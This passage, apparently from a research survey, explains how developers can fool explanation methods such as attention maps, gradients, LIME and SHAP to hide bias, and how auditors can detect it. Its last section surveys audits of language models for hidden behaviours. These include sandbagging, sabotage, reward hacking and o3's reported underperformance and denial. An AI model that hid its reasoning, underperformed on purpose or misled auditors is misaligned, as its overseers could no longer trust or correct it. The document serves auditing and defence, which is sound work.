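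Wang and colleagues used HotFlip to repeatedly replace the word with the largest gradient until the model's answer changed, and counted the replacements. For the original sentiment model, one replacement was enough in 31.7% of texts. With the first-word facade, a similar share, 31.4%, needed two, because HotFlip typically began by replacing the first word, which had no effect. The stop-word facade increased the count further, because HotFlip replaced stop words before the words that mattered. When the researchers also lowered the original model's gradients, HotFlip took an average of 6.6 replacements on sentiment and 5.5 on inference.

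Unlike a saliency map, HotFlip gives the auditor a chance to notice the problem, because she runs the model on each text with a word replaced. If replacing the word ranked most important leaves the answer unchanged in text after text, she has good reason to doubt the ranking.

### Why Integrated Gradients resists

Wang and colleagues argue that Integrated Gradients resists manipulation because it gives equal scores to models with equal outputs, and the merged model is similar enough to the original for this property to help. But plain gradients share this property and were easy to manipulate, so something else must explain the difference.

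The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Since Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$, its scores for the merged model split exactly into two parts:

$$\text{IG}_i(f + g) = \text{IG}_i(f) + \text{IG}_i(g)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property linearity. Plain gradients split in the same way, but their facade part can be arbitrarily large. For Integrated Gradients, completeness limits it, because the facade's scores must sum to the change in the facade's output:

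$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(g) = g(x) - g(x')$$

If the facade's output always stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero, its scores sum to between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. In the sine-wave example with a baseline of zero, the wave's rises and falls cancel almost completely. "The" gets a score of 0.008 and "Ms." gets 2, so "the" has 0.4% of the total instead of 83%.

This derivation is exact for a model's outputs, but Wang and colleagues computed their scores from the loss. The loss multiplies the facade's slopes by a factor that can vary along the line, so the slopes no longer cancel exactly. Their sum still remains small as long as the facade scores all classes almost equally along the whole line and the factor varies little.

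The bound also depends on the facade's output at the baseline, a text made of zero embeddings that no user could submit. The training loss doesn't control that output, since Wang and colleagues trained the facade only on real texts, but their results suggest that it was nearly uniform anyway. A developer who knew which baseline an auditor would use could try to train a facade whose output there is not close to uniform.

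Finally, the auditor must add up the gradients at enough points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300, and more if the scores do not add up to the change in output. For the sine wave, 10 evenly spaced points give "the" a score of −1.30, while 300 points give 0.006. With 10 points, the two words' scores sum to 0.70, but the output changed by 2.01, so the recommended check would expose the error. Wang and colleagues used 10 points and found that other numbers made little difference, which also suggests that their facades fluctuate less rapidly than the wave.

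### Lowering the original model's gradients

The resistance was much weaker on sentiment when Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original classifier to have low gradients. The table shows the percentage of texts in which Integrated Gradients gave the highest score to the first word or a stop word.

| Task and facade | Original | Merged | Merged, with lowered gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first word | 2.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
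| Sentiment, stop words | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.7 |
| Inference, first word | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Inference, stop words | 4.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

On sentiment, the first word's average share of the score rose to 29.8%, compared with 4.2% without the fine-tuning.

This does not contradict the bound, which limits the absolute size of the facade's scores. A saliency map shows relative scores, so a small facade score can stand out if the classifier's own scores shrink. They can shrink because completeness fixes only their sum. For example, fine-tuning could reduce scores of 5 and −4 for two words to 1 and 0. A facade score of 0.5 would then make up a third of the total absolute score instead of about a twentieth. This may have happened on sentiment, but Wang and colleagues did not test it or explain why the same fine-tuning had so little effect on inference.

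### Large scores that cancel

Completeness limits only the sum of the facade's scores. One word could get 200 and another −200, which would add nothing to the total but hide everything else on the map.

Wang and colleagues' first-word facade could not produce large Integrated Gradients scores that cancel out. On sentiment texts, the first word received 98.2% of the facade's score when the facade was used alone. The other words' scores were too small to cancel a large score on the first word, so the first word's score had to be about as small as the total. A facade that spreads large scores over at least two words would not have this limitation.

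Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, constructed an example of such cancellation for a bank's credit model. The original model has a weight of 0.9 on gender (1 for men and −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 40% of income in this example, so the bank can add the following term without changing any decision:

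$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}) = 0$$

A man with an income of 0.5 on the model's scale would pay 0.2 in taxes. With a linear score like this one and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies each input by its weight.

| Input | Score in the original model | Score with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.05 | 200.05 |
| Taxes | 0 | −200 |
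| Sum | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Gender's share of the absolute scores falls from 95% to 0.2%, although the model discriminates exactly as before. The scores also pass the completeness check. An auditor who sees whether each score is positive or negative might wonder why income and taxes have very large opposite effects, but many saliency maps, including those computed with Wang and colleagues' formula, show only absolute values.

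The trick requires inputs that are related in the same way in all real data. Text has some such inputs, since an opening bracket usually comes with a closing one. A facade could add a large number for the one bracket and subtract the same number for the other, but nobody appears to have tested this on a language model.

Anders and colleagues showed that direct training can also mislead Integrated Gradients on images. They fine-tuned image classifiers to keep their outputs while producing a heat map in the shape of the number 42, whatever the picture. In the networks trained against Integrated Gradients, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 94.6% on small pictures of clothing and from 92.5% to 91.6% on colour photographs. The resulting maps had a similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Anders and colleagues explain that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible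 pixel values. Training on real images determines a network's slopes along that part but doesn't constrain them in other directions.

The robustness that Wang and colleagues observed in Integrated Gradients is partly due to their particular facades, which were not trained to mislead this method. A developer who expected an auditor to use Integrated Gradients would probably train a facade to mislead it.

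### What a score of zero leaves open

Integrated Gradients can also miss a model's reliance on a word when there is no facade, because its scores depend on the baseline. Suppose a text consists of one word, the baseline is the zero embedding, and a model outputs 0.5 for the baseline, 0.5 for "Ms." and 0.9 for "Mr.". By completeness, "Ms." receives a score of zero because its output equals the baseline output, even though replacing it with "Mr." raises the output by 0.4.

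*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. For any behaviour near an input and any attribution score, there is a model that behaves that way and gets that score. The proof covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP. It assumes that the inputs vary continuously, that the baseline lies outside the region of interest, and that the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are.

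The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that they are common. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten ordinary networks on each of several datasets and tested whether the scores could identify the features the output was sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images. The test used small changes to numerical features, so it doesn't measure how well the methods detect the effect of swapping a word.

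An auditor interested in one word can avoid the arbitrary baseline by using a real text that differs only in that word. If the input contains "Ms." and the baseline contains "Mr.", all other embeddings are the same in both, so their scores are zero. By completeness, the score for the title is then

$$\text{IG}_{\text{title}} = f(\text{text with “Ms.”}) - f(\text{text with “Mr.”})$$

The right-hand side is the result of a swap test, which she can get with two queries and no gradients. A facade can change this result only by changing the model's output on one of the two texts.

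## Checking an explanation that may have been manipulated

An auditor who receives a model and a heat map from its developer can check the map in five steps, starting with those that need the least access and the least trust in the developer.

| Step | Access needed | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the suspect words | Sample texts | Some reading | The list may lack a proxy or a word nobody suspects |
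| Swap them in the finished model | Queries | Two queries per text | A proxy can keep the answer the same, or the developer may let the auditor query a different model |
| Compare unlike explanation methods | Queries for LIME and SHAP, weights for attention and gradients | Up to thousands of model runs per text | One manipulation can affect several methods, and methods also disagree on honest models |
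| Inspect all layers and vector lengths | Weights | Some programming, little computing | Ordinary values vary, and nobody has tested these measures on manipulated models |
| Ask for the training objective, code and data | The developer's cooperation | Negotiation, plus hours of computing to repeat the training | The developer can send false code, or may have picked one run out of many |

Swapping words is the most important check. If replacing "Ms." with "Mr." changes many answers, a map that leaves "Ms." blank is misleading, however the developer produced it. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) prove a version of this in *Deceptive AI Explanations*. If two texts differ in only one word and the model gives them different answers, an explanation that gives that word no importance in either text must be false. They note that a collection of texts may not contain such a pair, but an auditor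 who can query the model can write her own.

The person checking the explanation has to compile the list of words to check herself. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) assessed four explanation tools, including LIME, and found that none had a feature for examining the effect of sensitive attributes.

She also needs to know that the model answering her queries is the one the company uses. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the answers from a company's audit interface with those from a second, trusted source, which need not match the interface perfectly. Decisions that real applicants received might serve as the trusted source.

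Wang and colleagues recommend comparing explanations from methods that are "as varied as possible". Plain gradients and SmoothGrad would be a poor pair, because a facade made both misleading.

Inspecting the weights may not reveal a facade. When two networks run side by side without exchanging information, the weights between them are zero, which leaves visible blocks in each weight matrix. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the blocks by shuffling rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros. In preliminary experiments, this did not weaken the manipulation.

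If the developer hands over the training code and data, the auditor can train her own model and compare it with the developer's. If the code contains no penalty, but her model attends to gender words far more than the developer's does, she has good reason to doubt that the developer used that code. Attention also varies between ordinary training runs, but probably not by as much as a penalty changes it. In the replication by Habacker and colleagues, even the milder penalty cut BERT's highest attention on gender words by a factor of almost ten thousand.

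### Which checks expose which manipulation

In the next table, "tested" means researchers ran the check on a model manipulated in this way, and "inferred" means the result follows from how the manipulation works.

| Check | Attention penalty | Gradient penalty | Facade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in other layers | Inferred: shows the words | Unknown | Inferred: same as before the manipulation |
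| Plain gradients | Inferred: show the words | Tested: miss them | Tested: miss them |
| Integrated Gradients | Inferred: show the words | Tested: mostly miss them | Tested: mostly unaffected |
| LIME or SHAP | Inferred: show the words | Tested: mostly miss them | Inferred: unaffected |
| Word swaps | Inferred: reveal the reliance | Tested: reveal any remaining reliance | Inferred: reveal the reliance |

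The whole column for the attention penalty is inferred, because Pruthi and colleagues measured only attention and accuracy on their penalised models. Their penalty does not act on gradients or on BERT's lower layers, so both should behave much as they do in an ordinary model. A developer could extend the penalty to every layer, but it is unclear whether BERT would then stay accurate.

The explanation tests for the gradient penalty come from Dimanov and colleagues, who used tables of personal data instead of text. Their fine-tuning probably also removed much of the reliance, so "miss them" may be partly correct. The swap tests come from the 2025 hate speech experiments by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, who were trying to reduce bias, not hide it.

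A merged facade model keeps all the original classifier's attention heads and adds others, so the original attention maps are still available. Wang and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are also unaffected, because they don't use gradients, but they did not test this.

### One biography classifier

Suppose the auditor has a BERT classifier that labels biographies as surgeon or physician, and the developer's map highlights no gender words. She swaps the gender words in 1,000 biographies, and 60 predictions change, as in the earlier invented example. Only 8 change when she swaps place names. She can therefore reject the map as evidence that the classifier ignores gender.

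Someone checking the map can compare gradient methods to find out how the developer produced it. In Wang and colleagues' unmanipulated biography classifier, gender pronouns scored above average with both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, and an attention penalty should leave both scores roughly unchanged. The facade pushed the pronouns below average with plain gradients but not with Integrated Gradients, so the same split would suggest a facade. Low scores from both methods would suggest a gradient penalty.

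These patterns are only weak evidence of manipulation, because the pronouns' plain gradient score was originally just slightly above average, and scores probably vary between ordinary classifiers too. A map that looks the same for every text is stronger evidence. The first-word facade made the first word look most important in nearly all biographies, and an ordinary classifier is unlikely to rely most on that word so consistently.

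If the gender swap had changed only about as many answers as the place-name swap did, that would have supported the map's blank result for the gendered words. She would then have tested proxies.

### How a developer can fool LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that recognises such inputs and answers them differently:

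$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a biased classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one. A third classifier, the detector, selects which of the two provides the output. To train the detector, Slack and colleagues altered real records the way LIME or SHAP would, labelled the altered records as artificial, and mixed them with the real ones. They call this construction a scaffolding.

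They tested it on data about defendants (COMPAS), US communities and German loan applicants. For the loan data, the biased classifier used only gender, and the harmless one used the size of the loan payments relative to income. For the other two datasets, the biased classifier used only race, and the harmless one used an invented feature unrelated to race. The table shows how often the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanation. The last column gives the share of real records on which the version built to fool SHAP still agreed with the biased classifier.

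| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built against LIME always agreed with the biased classifier on real records. To fool SHAP on the communities data, however, the classifier had to change a quarter of its biased answers. With two invented features instead of one, the attack displaced race in only 67% to 71% of SHAP explanations. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the fixed total of SHAP scores, which tends to spread them over several features, including race.

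Changing LIME's settings did not weaken the attack, but switching to a different explanation method did help. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

Slack and colleagues tested their attack only on tabular data. It would probably work on text too, because LIME deletes words, and a biography with half its words missing should be easy to recognise. A careful swap of gendered words is much harder to detect, because "Mr. X practices medicine" is an ordinary sentence. A careless swap that leaves "she" in a text about "Mr. X" could reveal the audit.

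### Looking for the switch

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, try to detect the change from one classifier to the other. The auditor collects real records and the model's answers to them. For any new input, she finds the most similar real records and compares the typical distance to those with the same answer, $d_{\text{same}}$, with the distance to those with a different answer, $d_{\text{other}}$:

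$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Distances of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.75, which means the answer fits its surroundings, while distances of 1 and 3 give a suspicious score of 0.25. The auditor computes these scores for real inputs and for LIME's or SHAP's artificial ones, then measures how much lower the artificial inputs score overall. A large gap suggests that a different classifier is handling the artificial inputs.

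| Data | LIME, honest model | LIME, attack | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

With the right threshold, this method detects every attack in the table without a false alarm. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 works. For LIME, the threshold has to be between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor with a new dataset could not know that in advance.

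Carmichael and Scheirer also discard the artificial inputs with suspicious scores and compute the explanation from the rest. On COMPAS, this made race one of the most important features again. They cite other defences, such as Neighborhood SHAP and EMaP, that reduce the attack's effect by making the artificial inputs more realistic.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the product withstood more accurate detectors than SHAP alone did, and got worse more gradually than LIME. But they used detectors trained against LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector trained against the combination.

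All these defences assume that the model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones. Kumar and Kasyap (2026) claim in *Crushing the Evidence* that tabular models trained with a gradient penalty evade Carmichael and Scheirer's detector. This is plausible because such models don't switch behaviour between real and artificial inputs.

### Explaining a copy of the model

Another defence queries the suspect model with real records instead of artificial ones. Alvarez and Menzies (2023), in *Don't Lie to Me*, group the records by similarity, query the model with one record from each group, and train their own model on the outputs. They then apply LIME to this copy. For a dataset of 45,522 people, 512 queries were enough. Because every query is a real record, the scaffolding uses its biased classifier to respond, and the copy learns the bias.

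The copy's most important features had little or no overlap with those in the false explanations on every dataset except a medical survey, where they were identical. Even without an attack, the copy's explanations often differed from the original model's, with a median overlap of about 60%. Alvarez and Menzies do not claim that the method works against every kind of model built to give false explanations.

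Wang and colleagues consider removing a facade by fine-tuning the suspect model or distilling it (training a new model to imitate its answers). They point out that either step produces a different model. If the explanation then changes, the auditor can't tell whether she removed a manipulation or changed what the model relies on.

She can partly solve this by checking that both models give nearly the same answers before and after the gender swap. That check already shows her whether the original relies on gender, so the copy is mainly useful for finding other words to test on the original.

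Schneider and colleagues check a developer's explanations by training 35 networks to copy the suspect model's answers, computing an explanation from each, and testing whether the developer's explanations are outliers. The auditor sees only texts, answers and explanations, and the developer may have edited the explanations afterwards, for example by setting the scores of certain words to zero. On film reviews, the method reliably detected even small omissions, but it detected random noise in all cases only when the noise changed scores by up to 80%.

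Their analysis also indicates that leaving out a word adds roughly the square of its usual score to the measured difference. Hiding one word with a score of 0.4 adds about 0.16, but hiding two words with scores of 0.2 adds only about 0.08. A single "Ms." with a high score should therefore be harder to hide than several pronouns with small scores.

A detector trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive explanations was more than 90% accurate for large deceptions. For very small ones, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor would seldom have such labelled examples to train on.

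Participants noticed little difference between the original sentiment labels for film reviews and reversed labels with matching explanations. After exclusions, 140 participants rated how much they agreed that a label was correct. Their average agreement was 3.74 out of 5 for the original labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

Schneider and colleagues recommend that regulators give auditors access to the model. An auditor could then detect an edited explanation by computing her own. But if the developer had trained the model to produce a misleading explanation, her calculation would give the same result. Comparing the model with ordinarily trained copies might show that its attention or gradients are unusual, but Schneider and colleagues did not test this.

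### Fairwashing with a simple substitute

Developers sometimes explain a complex model with a simpler one, such as a short list of rules, that usually gives the same answers. High agreement between the two does not show that the complex model is fair. Suppose the complex model approves 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the simple model approves the same people plus 50 more women, the two models agree on 95% of people, but the simple model's gap is only 10 points.

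Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, searched for such substitutes systematically. They trained simple models to agree with a complex one as often as possible while keeping unfairness below a chosen limit. Using logistic regression, they could at least halve the apparent unfairness while matching the complex model's answer for more than 92% of people in income data, 96% in bank marketing, 81% in COMPAS and 90% in credit card data.

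The substitutes matched the complex model about as well on new people as on the people used to build them, and they also matched other complex models about as well. Testing an explanation on new cases is therefore unlikely to reveal manipulation. An auditor who can see the complex model's decisions should use them to measure the gap between men and women directly.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can observe the predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. The survey concludes that this limits what explanations can guarantee but does not make them useless in an audit.

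### Unsuspected words and agreement between methods

Swap tests require the auditor to guess which words matter, which is what she needed explanations for in the first place. This is a small problem for gender or race, where the law or the purpose of the audit often determines what to test. It is much more serious for accidental patterns. For example, few auditors would have thought to swap "Posting" when testing the newsgroup classifier that LIME exposed.

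She could instead mask every word in turn. For a biography of 60 tokens this takes 60 queries, or 60,000 for 1,000 biographies, which is feasible for a small classifier. But if "Ms." and "she" are each enough to determine the answer, masking either one alone doesn't change it. Testing all pairs would take another 1,770 queries per biography, and larger groups quickly become impractical. Masking also creates unnatural inputs that distort measurements and that a scaffolding could recognise.

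Explanations are therefore still useful for finding words to test. If any method highlights an unexpected word, the auditor can test it with a swap. But a manipulated explanation may omit the word she needs, so she can't treat the absence of unexpected words as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Using several methods makes such an omission less likely, but their agreement is weak evidence if a single training run can fool them all, which Dimanov and colleagues' result with six methods suggests is possible. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently. Low scores for "Ms." from attention, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are better evidence than low scores from three gradient methods, because a developer would probably have to fool each of the first three in a different way.

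Wang and colleagues expect that a developer can mislead each type of method with a suitable technique, but leave open whether one model could mislead all of them. Nobody appears to have published a text model that misleads attention maps, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP together while still relying on the hidden words. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) reports small changes to texts that changed the results of every explanation method it tested without changing the predictions. Those attacks alter the text instead of the model, so an auditor can avoid them by choosing her own texts.

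Even if all five methods gave misleading explanations of a model, its answers would still change when the auditor replaced the words it relies on, unless it could distinguish her test texts from ordinary ones.

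## Auditing present-day language models that might conceal what they use

In these experiments, researchers manipulated text models roughly the size of BERT or smaller. An auditor today is more likely to examine a model with billions of parameters that writes long answers. She can still swap "Ms." for "Mr." and compare what the model writes. But attention and gradient maps become harder to interpret, and the model may also write out reasoning before its answer, which is another kind of explanation.

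### From one label to a long answer

Every transformer computes attention weights and gradients, so a developer could add the same penalties when fine-tuning a large generative model. The BERT experiments do not show that such a model would stay as capable. The stronger penalty lowered output quality in the small translation models of Pruthi and colleagues, which gives some reason for doubt. But a larger model might have more ways to make up for the lost attention.

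A facade is more likely to change the output of a generative model than that of a classifier, because a generative model picks one token after another and a different choice at any step can change everything after it. If the facade altered one choice in a thousand, about 26% of 300-token answers would diverge from the original, though the new answers might be just as good.

Longer answers also produce more attention maps, because the model computes new attention weights for every token it writes. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a 300-token answer involves about 307,000 sets of weights. Information can also pass unnoticed through the model's own text. Suppose a prompt mentions "Ms. X" and the model begins a reference letter with "She". Later words can depend on that "She", so their maps may show no attention on "Ms." even though the title determined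 the pronoun. Swapping the title and comparing the whole letters avoids this problem.

Generative models often choose words partly at random, so a decision can change after a swap even if the model doesn't use the swapped word. To measure this, the auditor should also run each prompt twice without changing it. If 3% of decisions differ between identical prompts and 9% differ after a swap, only the excess of 6 percentage points is evidence that the model uses the swapped word.

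In their password test on an unmanipulated LLaMA-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that saliency methods favoured common words such as "the", "is" and "of", as well as sentence and paragraph breaks. With prompts of 10,000 tokens, more than 90% of the score could fall on irrelevant text. This is still better than scoring all tokens equally, since about 99% of such a prompt is irrelevant, but a reader would see mostly noise. A stop-word facade produces a similar map, so a map dominated by "the" and punctuation is weak evidence that a large generative model has been manipulated.

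Attention affects what these models write. Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in one prompt, and the model favoured the first. When they raised the raw attention scores of the message containing the second password, the probability of that password rose from about 14% to 40%, and the answer changed. They based an attribution method on this effect. It searches for the smallest changes in attention that make a given output more likely, and scores each token by the change it receives. The method located the relevant text better than existing methods. But it measures how attention to a token could affect the output, which may differ from how the model's own attention affected it. For example, the second password had a large effect once the researchers raised its attention scores, although the model had originally favoured the first.

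### Reasoning that omits a factor

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can read these steps without access to the weights, but the steps can omit a factor that influenced the answer, just as a heat map can.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application. Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision, although the financial details stayed the same. The reasoning never mentioned religion. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look sensible on its own, so the omission becomes visible only when someone compares the two, as in a swap test.

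Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and final output of five language models. In most cases the correlation between the two was below 0.6. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36% of the variation in the output's bias. An auditor who checked only the reasoning would miss much of the bias, though the reasoning still gives some evidence of it.

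Its value depends on whether the model happens to mention the factor. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that answered multiple-choice medical questions. One set of models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third low doses for Asian patients. The researchers confirmed each bias by comparing the models' answers to matched questions with and without the patient's characteristic.

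They then asked a second language model, acting as an auditor, to find the bias. It found racial bias most easily, followed by gender and then age. When it could only query the models, it did better on those that more often used the planted bias openly in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). As with an attention map, a mention of gender therefore gives an auditor something to test, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use gender.

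### An attack on the image, not the model

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) extend attacks on explanations to vision-language models, which process images and text together. Their attack, X-Shift, changes the input image but not the model's weights. They tested it on three versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image but does not write text.

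CLIP divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each. The heat map shows how similar each patch's vector is to the vector of a label such as "bench". X-Shift searches for small pixel changes that make the patch vectors more similar to the vector of another label, such as "ground", while the vector for the whole image still matches "bench".

In the main experiments, no probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. The maps changed by widely varying amounts across datasets and versions of CLIP. Babadi and Karimipour divided the number of patches highlighted in both maps by the number highlighted in either, and got ratios from 0.45 to 0.87. If both maps highlight equally many patches, the attack left between about 62% and 93% of the highlighted patches unchanged.

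An auditor can avoid X-Shift by choosing her own images, but a radiologist who receives a scan and a heat map from someone else lacks that protection. The experiment does not show that a developer could train a large generative model to produce false maps for every input.

### Who or what hides the reliance

A model's reliance on a factor can stay hidden because the developer deliberately hides it, because ordinary training happens to produce a misleading explanation, or because the model itself acts to conceal it. The experiments with attention penalties, gradient penalties and facades are evidence only about the first case.

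The clinical models are the clearest evidence that concealment can arise as a side effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the biases deliberately, but they trained the models only on which answer to choose, so any omission of race or age from the reasoning was untrained. The loan example is probably another case, since nothing in it suggests that Anthropic trained the model to leave out religion. Attention can also understate how much a model relies on a word when training includes no penalty on attention to it, as happened with the applicants' ranks in the reference letters.

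There is some evidence that models conceal things on their own, but it concerns what they do and write, not their attention or gradients. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically did badly on a fictional test of dangerous capabilities and then denied it. Researchers have also found that models can be trained to evade monitors of their internal activations. Neither finding shows that a model would arrange its attention weights to mislead an auditor without being trained to do so.

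The cause matters to an auditor because it determines whom she can trust. If the model conceals something or its training had an unintended effect, the developer has reason to help her and can supply genuine weights, data and records. If the developer is hiding something, the auditor has to verify each of these herself.

### Searches for planted behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour and another tries to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up such a game with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting faults in how training scores its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

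Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic both developed and tested the agents on this game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

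For AuditBench, a broader study, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, a generous standard. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools, each added to ordinary chat.

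| Added tool | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Queries without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Queries with control of the format | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with prompts from a helper model | Queries with control of the format | 51.6% |
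| Pushing the model's internal vectors towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

Much of the improvement came from the helper model. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Honesty steering hurt the agent's performance because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

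Tools that read internal vectors helped with some models. When the agent had to discover that a model was sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal vectors into features people can label. It succeeded in 15 runs with two of the query-based tools. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

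Cywiński and colleagues studied a case closer to the occupation classifiers. They trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each to give advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller model then guessed the gender. A denial gave it no useful information when it had only ordinary questions and answers. When the researchers wrote the beginning of an answer and let the trained model continue, the guesses were right more than 90% of the time. Tools for examining the trained model's internals also helped, but less.

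A swap test on the prompt would not have found this secret, because the gender was not in the input. The model had learned it during training and used it with everyone. Swap tests measure reliance on words in the text, but a large model can also act on something it learned in training.

AuditBench, the gender experiment and the clinical audits did not use attention maps or gradient saliency maps, so their results do not settle whether such maps help. *Pando* (2026) provides a way to test this. It fine-tunes language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields according to a decision tree. Because the fields the tree uses are known, researchers can check whether a tool gives them high scores.

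The training method can distort comparisons between questioning a model and reading its internals. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that some of the released Pando models gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, because they had been trained to write only "yes" or "no". Questioning therefore looks less useful on these models than it would be on an ordinary chat model. In an earlier version of Cywiński and colleagues' experiment, small training sets left such clear traces in the models' activations that tools for reading internals looked unrealistically effective. They corrected this by mixing unrelated conversations into the training data.

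Some techniques also work less well on models that researchers did not prepare for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested these techniques on Qwen3 models, which give false answers to certain questions because of censorship. Writing the start of the model's answer for it drew out notably more true facts. Having the model continue a user's message had worked well in the gender experiment, but here it produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning.

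### False alarms

An audit also has to recognize models that aren't hiding anything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives. In 160 person-hours, the team classified only one model correctly, while random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. The team wrongly classified all three harmless models as deliberately doing badly.

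In another 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Both underperforming models returned to full performance after each was shown a single correct answer to a test question. But this sometimes improved innocent models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. A capable team with access to the weights can therefore be wrong about most of the models it examines, though one team and so few models are not enough to estimate success rates reliably.

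Auditing worked better in an easier game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and scores identified only one saboteur. It had flagged damaging conversations with the other two, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so the audit does not show that the same procedure would catch a model that does.

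### What each kind of access adds

An auditor can run word swaps and the most successful tools in AuditBench with only queries to the model. The AuditBench tools need more than an ordinary chat window, because the auditor must be able to write the start of the model's answer, let the model write the user's next message, or remove the chat format. Cywiński and colleagues report that outside auditors who test models before release generally have only query access, so they can use these tools only if that access includes such options.

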